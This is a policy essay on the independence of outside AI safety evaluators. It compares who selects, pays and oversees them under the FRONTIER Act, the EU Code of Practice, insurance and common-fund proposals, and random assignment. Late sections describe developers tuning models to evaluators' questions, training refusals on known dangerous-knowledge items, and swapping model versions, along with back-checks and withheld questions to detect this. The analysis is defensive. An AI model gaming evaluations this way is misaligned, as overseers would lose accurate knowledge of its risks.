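California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to disclose to what extent they use outside evaluators but does not require them to hire any. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July bill from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as laws the bill was meant to override.

New York City does require audits of a much narrower kind of AI. Since July 2023 it has enforced a law that bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for racial and sex bias within the past year. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the employer or the tool's vendor, but either of them can choose and pay the auditor. Employers must publish a summary of the results.

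In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports. Many of the others may not have used a tool covered by the law, but outsiders could not tell, because each employer decided for itself whether the law applied. A good rule on auditors' independence achieves little if the evaluated party can decide it doesn't need an audit. The FRONTIER Act avoids much of this problem by basing its duties on computing power, revenue and spending.

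### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most advanced models. Developers that sign it must normally have independent external evaluators test these models, as well as testing the models themselves.

A developer can skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed a full assessment. The second is when the developer looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and could not appoint any. It must then allow for the added uncertainty. The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but a developer could meet its conditions by offering terms that no qualified evaluator would accept.

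The developer chooses the evaluator and must explain its choice to the European Commission's AI Office. The code sets qualifications for expertise, security and confidentiality, but does not limit how much an evaluator may earn from one developer. It does require developers to give the AI Office any available reports from outside evaluators in a way that lets the evaluators decide what to publish.

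After a model's release, developers must also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to it, including to a version with few safeguards. Developers may not retaliate legally or technically against evaluators who follow the rules and publish what they find. These requirements address evaluators' dependence on developers for access unusually directly, though developers still decide which applicants meet their published criteria.

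Under the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, regardless of which evaluator the developer chose. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine developers that refuse access.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Anthropic has circulated its own bill in Congress, and Politico published the confidential draft on October 16, 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not need a licence, and safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

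Without licences, small research groups could start evaluating models sooner. But the government would lose the main penalty in the FRONTIER Act, which is revoking an evaluator's licence.

The next month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlined a stricter system in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called for laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside AI laboratories, and for government power to block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would let established companies shape regulation to suit themselves.

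Evaluators who work inside a company can catch problems before release, but they may become too friendly with its staff, as factory auditors can when they return to the same factory. Rotating evaluators would help, but each new one would need time to learn the company's systems.

Evaluators' independence also depends on who employs them. Under the SAFE AI Act, they would work for the government, so politicians rather than developers could threaten their income. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre, officially an independent division, had begun reporting informally to a White House office. A government that wants its country to lead in AI might be as reluctant as a developer to see a damaging report.

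| Text | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Who sees the report first | Who can punish a false report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July version), annual audit | Developer | Developer | Developer | No specific penalty for auditors |
| FRONTIER Act (July version), IVO assessment | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Developer | Developer and government together | Commerce Department, by revoking the licence |
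| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government | Government | Government | Government, as employer |
| Connecticut pilot | Developer, from up to five approved IVOs | Developer | Probably the developer | Consumer protection department, through its approvals |
| California SB 813 (failed) | Developer, from accredited bodies | Developer | Probably the developer | Attorney general, through accreditation |
| New York City hiring law | Employer or vendor | Employer or vendor | Employer or vendor | No specific penalty for auditors |
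| EU Code of Practice | Developer | Not specified | Usually the developer | No specific penalty for evaluators |

### Should private verifiers compete for developers?

The idea behind IVOs comes largely from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who proposed "regulatory markets" in which companies must buy oversight from licensed private regulators. Dean Ball, a policy writer, has argued for a similar system, and the nonprofit Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation. Supporters argue that governments understand advanced AI less well than its developers do, and that fixed rules soon become outdated. They say private verifiers could hire specialists and update their methods quickly, and competition would reward those with better and cheaper tests.

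Nat Purser, who directs US policy at AVERI, an organization that works on auditing, praised the July bill's "strong auditing provisions" in a comment published by Capitol Releases but also asked for changes. AVERI has an interest in laws that require audits.

AI Frontiers argues that competition will not have this effect if developers choose and pay the verifiers, because a verifier can win business by being lenient. The article argues for compulsory liability insurance instead, which would put insurers' own money at risk.

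New York's vehicle emissions tests support the critics, since garages there competed for customers by being lenient even though they were licensed. But New York had to supervise more than 11,000 garages. The Commerce Department might have fewer than ten IVOs and would receive every report they wrote, so it could supervise them far more closely.

Supporters want private verifiers partly because the government knows too little about AI, but supervising verifiers closely also requires expertise. The government would have to judge their methods and notice when one was too lenient. Hadfield answers that the government can set the outcomes it wants and hold verifiers responsible for achieving them. That works better for frequent harms, such as ordinary fraud, than for catastrophes, because a lenient verifier could approve dangerous models for years before one caused a disaster.

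## Fitting assignment, common funds and fixed fees to AI evaluation

In the Gujarat experiment, an engineer could visit a factory about ten days after the auditor and measure the same chimney again. The study included hundreds of factories, and any of dozens of audit firms could do the work. AI evaluation is a much smaller field. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that probably only a few hundred people worked full time on evaluating their safety.

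Models also change faster than factories. Evaluators often get only days with a model, and rarely more than a few weeks. The developer may update the model in that time, or substitute a weaker version when its servers are busy, without telling anyone. If the model is still secret, nobody can examine it without the developer's help.

A pollution reading has an agreed unit and a legal limit. AI evaluators use different scoring rules and different ideas of how a disaster might happen, and they often don't state what a model would have to do to fail.

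Experience may not show who was right, because catastrophes are rare. Suppose each of four developers has a 1% chance of causing one each year, and lenient evaluation raises that to 2%. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is then 82% with strict evaluators and 67% with lenient ones, so a government would learn very little from five such years about whether its evaluators were strict or lenient. This makes it impractical to pay evaluators according to whether their predictions of catastrophe come true. A fee could still depend on the accuracy of predictions about more frequent events, such as whether outsiders will break a particular safeguard within three months.

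### A lottery with four developers and three evaluators

Suppose developers A, B, C and D each need one evaluation a year, and evaluators X, Y and Z are all qualified. If a public body draws an evaluator for each developer separately, A has a one-in-three chance of getting X each year, even after X writes a harsh report.

Separate draws would make evaluators' incomes erratic. In any year there is a 56% chance that at least one of the three evaluators gets no work, and a 33% chance that one gets three or four developers. The public body could instead give two developers to one evaluator and one to each of the others, chosen at random. Each developer would still be assigned to each evaluator once in three years on average. But the body should announce all four results together, because if it announced them one at a time, the last developer could work out its evaluator in advance half the time.

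The Gujarat lottery drew on 42 audit firms in its first year, so a factory could hardly prepare for a particular one. If a developer's evaluator is drawn at random from only three, the developer can guess which one it will get a third of the time. After five independent draws, there is a 62% chance that it has worked with all three. It could study the tests each evaluator tends to use or offer jobs to the evaluators' staff. A rule against assigning the same evaluator two years in a row would limit familiarity but make the draw easier to predict.

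| Evaluators eligible for a developer | How often it meets each one | Chance of guessing the next one | Chance if repeats in consecutive years are banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Every third year on average | 1 in 3 | 1 in 2 |
| Two | Every second year on average | 1 in 2 | Certain |
| One | Every year | Certain | No evaluator available every second year |

Conflicts of interest can easily shrink the pool. If X has recently sold security advice to A, only Y and Z can evaluate A. If Y's director also used to work for A, only Z can, and the selection is no longer random. A developer could even deliberately disqualify a strict evaluator by hiring it for a small consulting job. Whoever runs the lottery would have to forbid evaluators in the pool from selling other services to any developer they might be assigned to evaluate.

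If X lost its approval altogether, Y and Z would have two developers each. That is 50% more work than the previous average, and they might have to take it on at short notice.

A real pool might be even smaller, because evaluators specialise. Apollo Research concentrates on deception, SecureBio on biology, and Transluce, another nonprofit, on models' internal workings. A lottery for a biology test might have only one qualified entrant.

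A lottery also doesn't make a developer cooperate. A company that disliked its evaluator could delay documents or limit how many questions the evaluator could ask the model each hour. Random assignment would therefore need a law or contract that guaranteed whichever evaluator was chosen the same access.

Fast releases are easier to deal with, because the public body could draw an evaluator for a year or two instead of for each model. A team would then be ready when the next model appeared. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for its November reviews, and an evaluator new to a company would probably need longer because it would have to learn the company's systems.

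### Fixed fees and escrow

The Gujarat researchers could set a fair flat fee because they knew roughly what a proper audit cost. An AI evaluator often cannot predict how much work a model will need. Suppose an evaluator agrees to a $300,000 fee and expects to spend $250,000. Halfway through, the model behaves strangely in a few tests, and finding out why would cost another $100,000 in staff time and computing. If the evaluator investigates, it will lose $50,000 instead of making the $50,000 profit it expected.

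A contract could deal with this by adding a reserve, held by a neutral party, that the evaluator can spend without the developer's permission. Any unspent money could pay for checks on other evaluations. It should not go to the evaluator, which would then have a reason to ignore odd results, or back to the developer, which would then have a reason to resent a thorough investigation.

The contract should also specify how much the evaluator can use the model. Brundage and colleagues list severe usage limits among the practical problems evaluators face, and a developer can impose such limits to pressure an evaluator without changing its fee.

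Escrow could also make it harder for a developer to leave an evaluation silently, which METR's agreement with four companies allowed. If the escrow holder published the date of each deposit and the names of the two parties, readers would know to ask for a missing report, much as a trial registry helps them find an unpublished drug trial.

### The AI Assessment Fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a common fund that would both select and pay evaluators. The proposal takes its inspiration from the German inspection association TÜV. After a boiler explosion at a brewery killed one person in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. Koivula and Tlaie want AI companies to create a similar institution before the first disaster.

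Each company might pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie put the leading companies' capital spending at $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million. They compare this with what large US companies pay for financial audits.

Capital spending has since grown. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned to spend up to $205 billion in 2026. Alphabet would contribute 0.05% of that, or $102.5 million. Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. At the same rate, the four companies' combined $740 billion would give the fund $370 million a year.

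These figures are upper bounds, because the companies' budgets also cover things like Amazon's warehouses and data centres for cloud customers. The formula could also miss large developers that rent their computing power. Such a company records the rent as an operating cost, so it could spend $30 billion on training models and owe almost nothing. A charge on all computing used for AI development, owned or rented, would be harder to avoid.

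The fund might struggle to spend the money well. If one evaluator cost $500,000 a year, including computing, $370 million would pay for 740 people, probably more than the whole field employed in January. Even a tenth of that sum would pay for 74. At first, the fund might do more good by training evaluators than by buying evaluations.

### Who would run the fund

Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to administer the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, would bring the founding companies together and supply the first money, perhaps by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, initially managed that fund. Koivula and Tlaie leave open who would appoint the new fund's directors.

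That choice matters because the forum's members would be the evaluated parties, and the forum favours limiting evaluators' access. The Health Effects Institute also takes money from a regulator. An AI fund would have no such opposing funder unless it recruited one, for example a government or a group of large customers.

It would also depend heavily on a few companies, and only a levy would stop them from leaving. On the 2026 figures, losing Meta would cut its income by a fifth and losing Amazon would cut it by almost a third.

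The plan includes sensible rules for evaluators, who would need a record of finding weaknesses in models and good security of their own, and would have to rotate between companies. They could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. But a voluntary fund can impose few sanctions on its own contributors, and choosing an evaluator does not give that evaluator access to a secret model. Tlaie was a fellow at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' safety practices and might itself qualify for the fund's money.

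Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, poses another difficulty. Koivula and Tlaie mention it only briefly and suggest that an independent nonprofit would help. The nonprofit could collect spending figures and release dates without passing them to rivals. But companies that used the fund to agree on what to pay evaluators would be fixing a price as buyers. An evaluator left off the approved list might accuse the companies of a boycott. An agreement to hold back models until the fund had assessed them might look like a joint restriction on supply.

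The companies could reduce these risks by leaving fees and the choice of evaluators entirely to the nonprofit, and by each deciding for itself when to release its models. A compulsory levy would largely avoid the problem, because companies that pay what a law requires have not agreed with one another to do so.

### Other possible payers

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to having the developer pay: insurers, pools of money that a regulator administers, industry-wide levies, business customers in high-stakes fields, and combinations of these. They think even a small levy could support a much larger field. They are most interested in insurers and regulators, who have more to gain from an accurate assessment than from a satisfied client.

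But they don't recommend any of these yet. They find little evidence on how well the alternatives work and think it is still unclear which would suit AI, so they call for research. Their caution is notable because two of them work for the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that could gain if insurers paid for evaluations.

Business customers would have good reasons to want accurate evaluations. A hospital that plans to use a model to advise doctors could lose patients' trust, or worse, if the evaluation were wrong. But a second hospital could rely on the same report without paying for it, as some investors did with credit ratings. Customers also have little power to demand access to a model before its release.

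### Insurers that pay for evaluations

If an insurer hires the evaluator, a lenient report costs the insurer money. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $2 billion, and the evaluator puts the chance of a full claim at 1% a year. The insurer must charge at least $20 million a year to cover expected claims. If the true chance is 3%, expected claims are $60 million a year, and an insurer that charges $20 million will lose $40 million a year on average. If the evaluator exaggerates the risk, a rival with a better estimate can offer a lower price.

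Insurers also gain by making their customers safer. An article by the Institute for Law & AI gives the example of car insurers, which offer safety training and monitor how customers drive. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, describes how the fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752 encouraged people to build in brick.

A law could require developers to buy insurance, as AI Frontiers recommends. But Trout (2025) warns in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that a badly designed requirement would achieve little. If many AI companies had to carry about $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm, insurers would exclude catastrophes wherever the law allowed it. The largest developers would use captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. A captive that hired an evaluator would be spending the developer's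 own money.

Trout would instead require only the most advanced developers to buy insurance, with at least $2 billion of cover for specific catastrophes. The law would ban pure captives and accept only insurers with strong finances. Trout works for the AI Underwriting Company, though the company did not fund the research.

The ordinary market probably could not supply this much cover. After talking to insurers, Trout expects that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover, for a yearly premium of about 6% to 10% of the maximum payout. A $300 million policy would then cost about $18 million to $30 million a year. Trout expects few or no offers well above $500 million.

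Trout therefore suggests that developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they refuse, the government could make insurance companies share the risk through a joint association. Both have precedents in nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power stations and adjusts each station's premium according to the results.

A mutual would give developers a reason to watch one another. If one of four equal members made a mistake that led to a $2 billion claim, each would lose $500 million. But the companies the mutual evaluates would also own it, and Trout suggests they could lend it engineers. They might all prefer a cheap inspection, or hesitate to impose a rule on a rival that would later apply to them. An insurer outside their control would be more independent but know less about the technology.

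### Lessons from cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers would evaluate developers well. Cyber insurers had little data on past incidents, and attackers kept changing their methods. Many insurers still assess customers with long questionnaires, partly because customers and brokers resist more intrusive checks. Prices depend mostly on a customer's revenue and industry, so a company that improves its security may save little. If AI insurers compete in the same way, developers could shop for an insurer that barely evaluates them rather than for a lenient evaluator.

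Trout is more optimistic about prices. In 2017, the year of the huge WannaCry and NotPetya cyberattacks, cyber insurers' claims came to only 32.4% of the premiums they earned. Both accounts can be right, because an insurer can charge enough overall without knowing which of its customers are safe. Evaluations matter only if the insurer uses them to tell customers apart. Trout accepts that this will be hard in AI but notes that an insurer can still require specific precautions before covering a company.

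An insurer may also reduce its costs without preventing harm. Schwarcz and Wolff report that lawyers provided by cyber insurers sometimes discourage investigators from recording which safeguards a company had, because the information could help someone sue. An AI insurer might have the same reason to keep an evaluator's findings private.

Liability law affects this temptation. According to Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, a developer is generally liable only if it neglected an established precaution that would have prevented the harm. An insurer can then save money by keeping the accepted standard of care low. Trout prefers strict liability, under which the developer pays for the harm whether or not it was careless. The insurer would then gain less from legal argument and more from prevention.

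### Losses too large to insure

A payout limit also weakens the insurer's interest in accuracy. Suppose a disaster would cause $100 billion of damage, and a precaution would cut the yearly chance of it from 1% to 0.5%. The precaution is worth $500 million a year to society. An insurer that pays at most $2 billion saves only $10 million a year on average, so it has little reason to insist on a precaution that costs more than $10 million a year.

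Trout answers that safety efforts probably stop increasing once potential losses become large enough. That is plausible if the same weakness leads to both moderate and extreme disasters. For example, a developer that keeps thieves from stealing its model reduces both risks. But an evaluator working for the insurer might neglect a danger that arises only in extreme disasters, because the insurer would lose no more from those than from a $2 billion accident.

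Governments could cover larger losses. Trout (2024) proposes that developers pay the state directly for this protection, at prices that reflect each company's risk. The state would then have money at stake in the evaluation. Trout acknowledges that no government could compensate the victims of a disaster that threatened humanity's survival.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes another source of money, the catastrophe bond. Investors put money into a separate company, which holds it as security, and the developer pays them a regular return. A specified catastrophe would trigger a claim on their money. Like investors in ordinary bonds, they would not be neutral payers. They would want a good evaluation before buying the bond, but once they owned it, they would want to avoid a report that lowered its price.

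For now, most insurers are retreating from AI. According to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report by the think tank CSIS, more than 60 US insurers filed this year to exclude AI from future policies. Specialist AI policies usually cover at most $25 million to $50 million, and OpenAI has reportedly been able to buy only about $300 million of cover. One faulty model could also harm thousands of policyholders at once, so insurers can't rely on their usual method of spreading risk among unrelated customers.

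According to CSIS, insurers are retreating mainly because they do not know which models their customers run or whether the promised safeguards exist. Among other measures, it wants governments to license independent verifiers to supply that information. Insurers may therefore need trustworthy evaluators before they can become major payers. If the developer hired those verifiers, the original conflict of interest would return.

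### Regulatory markets

Hadfield's plan for licensed private regulators depends on competition between them. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) expect the regulators to compete on cost and efficiency, and expect the threat of losing their licences to keep their standards high. Jack Clark works for Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to hire a regulator.

Their example is testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The government would set a date by which developers must hire a licensed company to attack their models' safeguards. A group of experts would decide whether each applicant's methods justified high confidence in the results. The standard could start as a general principle and become more specific as the experts gained experience. Judging methods is more practical than waiting for an attack, but the government would be assessing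 the quality of the tests rather than the outcome it cares about.

Hadfield and Clark warn that competition may fail if only two or three companies develop a particular kind of AI. Even with four developers, if three private regulators each had at least one client, two of them would have only one. Such a regulator would lose its whole income if a strict report drove its client away, and it would have no other clients whose trust it could lose by being lenient.

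Having few developers also weakens one of the plan's advantages. Hadfield and Clark suggest that a government could supervise five or ten private regulators instead of, for example, 1,000 companies. Supervising three private regulators instead of four developers would save almost no work. Hadfield and Clark hope for a global market in which several countries license the same regulators, which could bring those regulators more clients. The plan would suit the thousands of businesses that use AI in banking or hiring much better than the few that build the most advanced models.

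### Public evaluators

A government can more easily do the evaluations itself when there are few developers. If four developers each released three major models a year, and each evaluation took 20 people two months, the government would need the equivalent of 40 full-time staff. The UK AI Security Institute already has more than 100 technical staff. Monitoring developers between releases would take more people, but not thousands.

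*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine systems of inspection, including those for aircraft, radio devices and the computer security of nuclear plants. Public bodies tended to do more of the work themselves where an accident could badly harm outsiders, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and checks were expensive. They also did more in industries dominated by a few companies. By contrast, private laboratories do most of the testing of radio devices, because there are many devices and each poses relatively little danger.

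For this reason, Stein and colleagues want public bodies to take a direct part in tests that involve critical risks and access to a model's internal workings. Under public supervision, private evaluators could check management and security practices and run simpler tests that need only the model's answers. The government could also appoint private specialists from a pool, so that the developer did not choose them. Taxes and industry fees would pay for the system, which might eventually need hundreds of staff in the United States or the European Union.

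Stein and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison describes who inspects each industry and does not measure whether the inspections work. Hadfield and Clark give a counterexample from aviation, where a badly underfunded US regulator relied on Boeing to certify much of its own work before two 737 MAX crashes. Public evaluators need steady funding, the skills to question what a company tells them, and protection from political pressure.

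### Back-checks with repeat runs and withheld questions

Back-checks, in which a second team repeats some of the first team's tests, would help under any of these arrangements. Nobody appears to have measured AI evaluators' accuracy this way, but the basic design could follow the one used in Gujarat.

First, the developer would have to preserve an exact copy of the model and its settings. Otherwise, a different score might only mean that the model had changed. Brundage and colleagues report that small differences in settings, model versions or even the timing of requests can substantially change the results. They mention early work on "model fingerprints", which could help outsiders notice a substitution.

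The second team would then allow for chance. Suppose a model completes 40% of 200 randomly chosen hacking tasks. If the second team drew another 200 tasks of the same kind, its result could differ by almost ten percentage points by chance alone. With 2,000 tasks each, a gap of more than about three points would be suspicious. The teams should agree on the acceptable gap before they see the results.

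The second team could repeat a random fifth of the tests in every report, without telling the first team which ones. This suits a field that produces few evaluations better than checking one complete report in five, which would leave most of them unchecked. The second team should come from outside the pool of three evaluators, preferably from a university or public institute, because a rival might exaggerate an error to win business or overlook one in the hope of the same favour later.

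Withholding questions would expose a different problem, tuning a model to the test. Brundage and colleagues report that developers often decline to promise that they will not train models on evaluators' tests. An evaluator could write 400 questions, divide them at random and give the developer only half. If the model later answered 70% of the shared questions correctly but only 52% of the withheld ones, chance would be very unlikely to explain the gap, and the developer would probably have tuned the model to the questions it was given.

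In a test for dangerous knowledge, the evaluator should look for the opposite pattern, in which the model looks safer on familiar questions than on withheld ones. This could happen if a developer who had seen questions about making a virus trained the model to refuse those exact questions, but the model still answered slightly different ones.

A withheld question stops being secret once the evaluator sends it to the developer's servers. If an evaluator had 1,000 questions and used 100 on each new model from a developer, it would have none left for that developer after ten models. It could reuse questions by running the model on computers that the developer cannot monitor, but then it would have to protect the model from theft.

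Neither method can settle what a score means. Two teams may agree that a model completed 40% of the hacking tasks and still disagree about whether it is safe to release. To check that judgment, a second evaluator could examine the same evidence and write its conclusion before seeing the first one's. If they disagreed, readers would see how much the finding depended on the choice of evaluator, though not which evaluator was right.

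### Small trials of each arrangement

| Arrangement | Evidence elsewhere | Main obstacle in AI | Smallest useful trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | False reports fell by about 80% in Gujarat, alongside other changes | Few evaluators can replace one another | Two developers each accept an evaluator drawn from the same three for a year |
| Fixed fee | Part of the Gujarat package; its separate effect is unknown | Evaluators cannot predict the work a model will need | One contract adds a reserve that the evaluator controls |
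| Escrow | Common in arbitration; its effect on findings is unknown | The developer still chooses the evaluator | A neutral holder takes one fee and announces that the evaluation has begun |
| Common fund | The Health Effects Institute has published findings unwelcome to its sponsors | A few payers share the same interests, and the fund cannot compel access | A fund pays for the same test of each contributor's newest public model |
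| Payment by insurers | Nuclear insurers inspect plants, but cyber insurers often rely on questionnaires | The worst losses far exceed any policy | An insurer commissions an evaluation before renewing one policy and publishes a summary |
| Regulatory market | New York garages competed by passing more cars | Too few clients, and outcomes too rare to judge | A government asks two applicants for a licence to test the same model and compares their work |
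| Public evaluators | Common in aviation and nuclear power, with mixed results | Shortage of experts, and the government's own interest in AI | A public institute runs one deep-access test on every leading developer's next model |
| Back-checks | Part of the Gujarat package; they may also have improved reporting on their own | Models change, and scores vary by chance | A university repeats a fifth of the tests on a preserved model and adds withheld questions |
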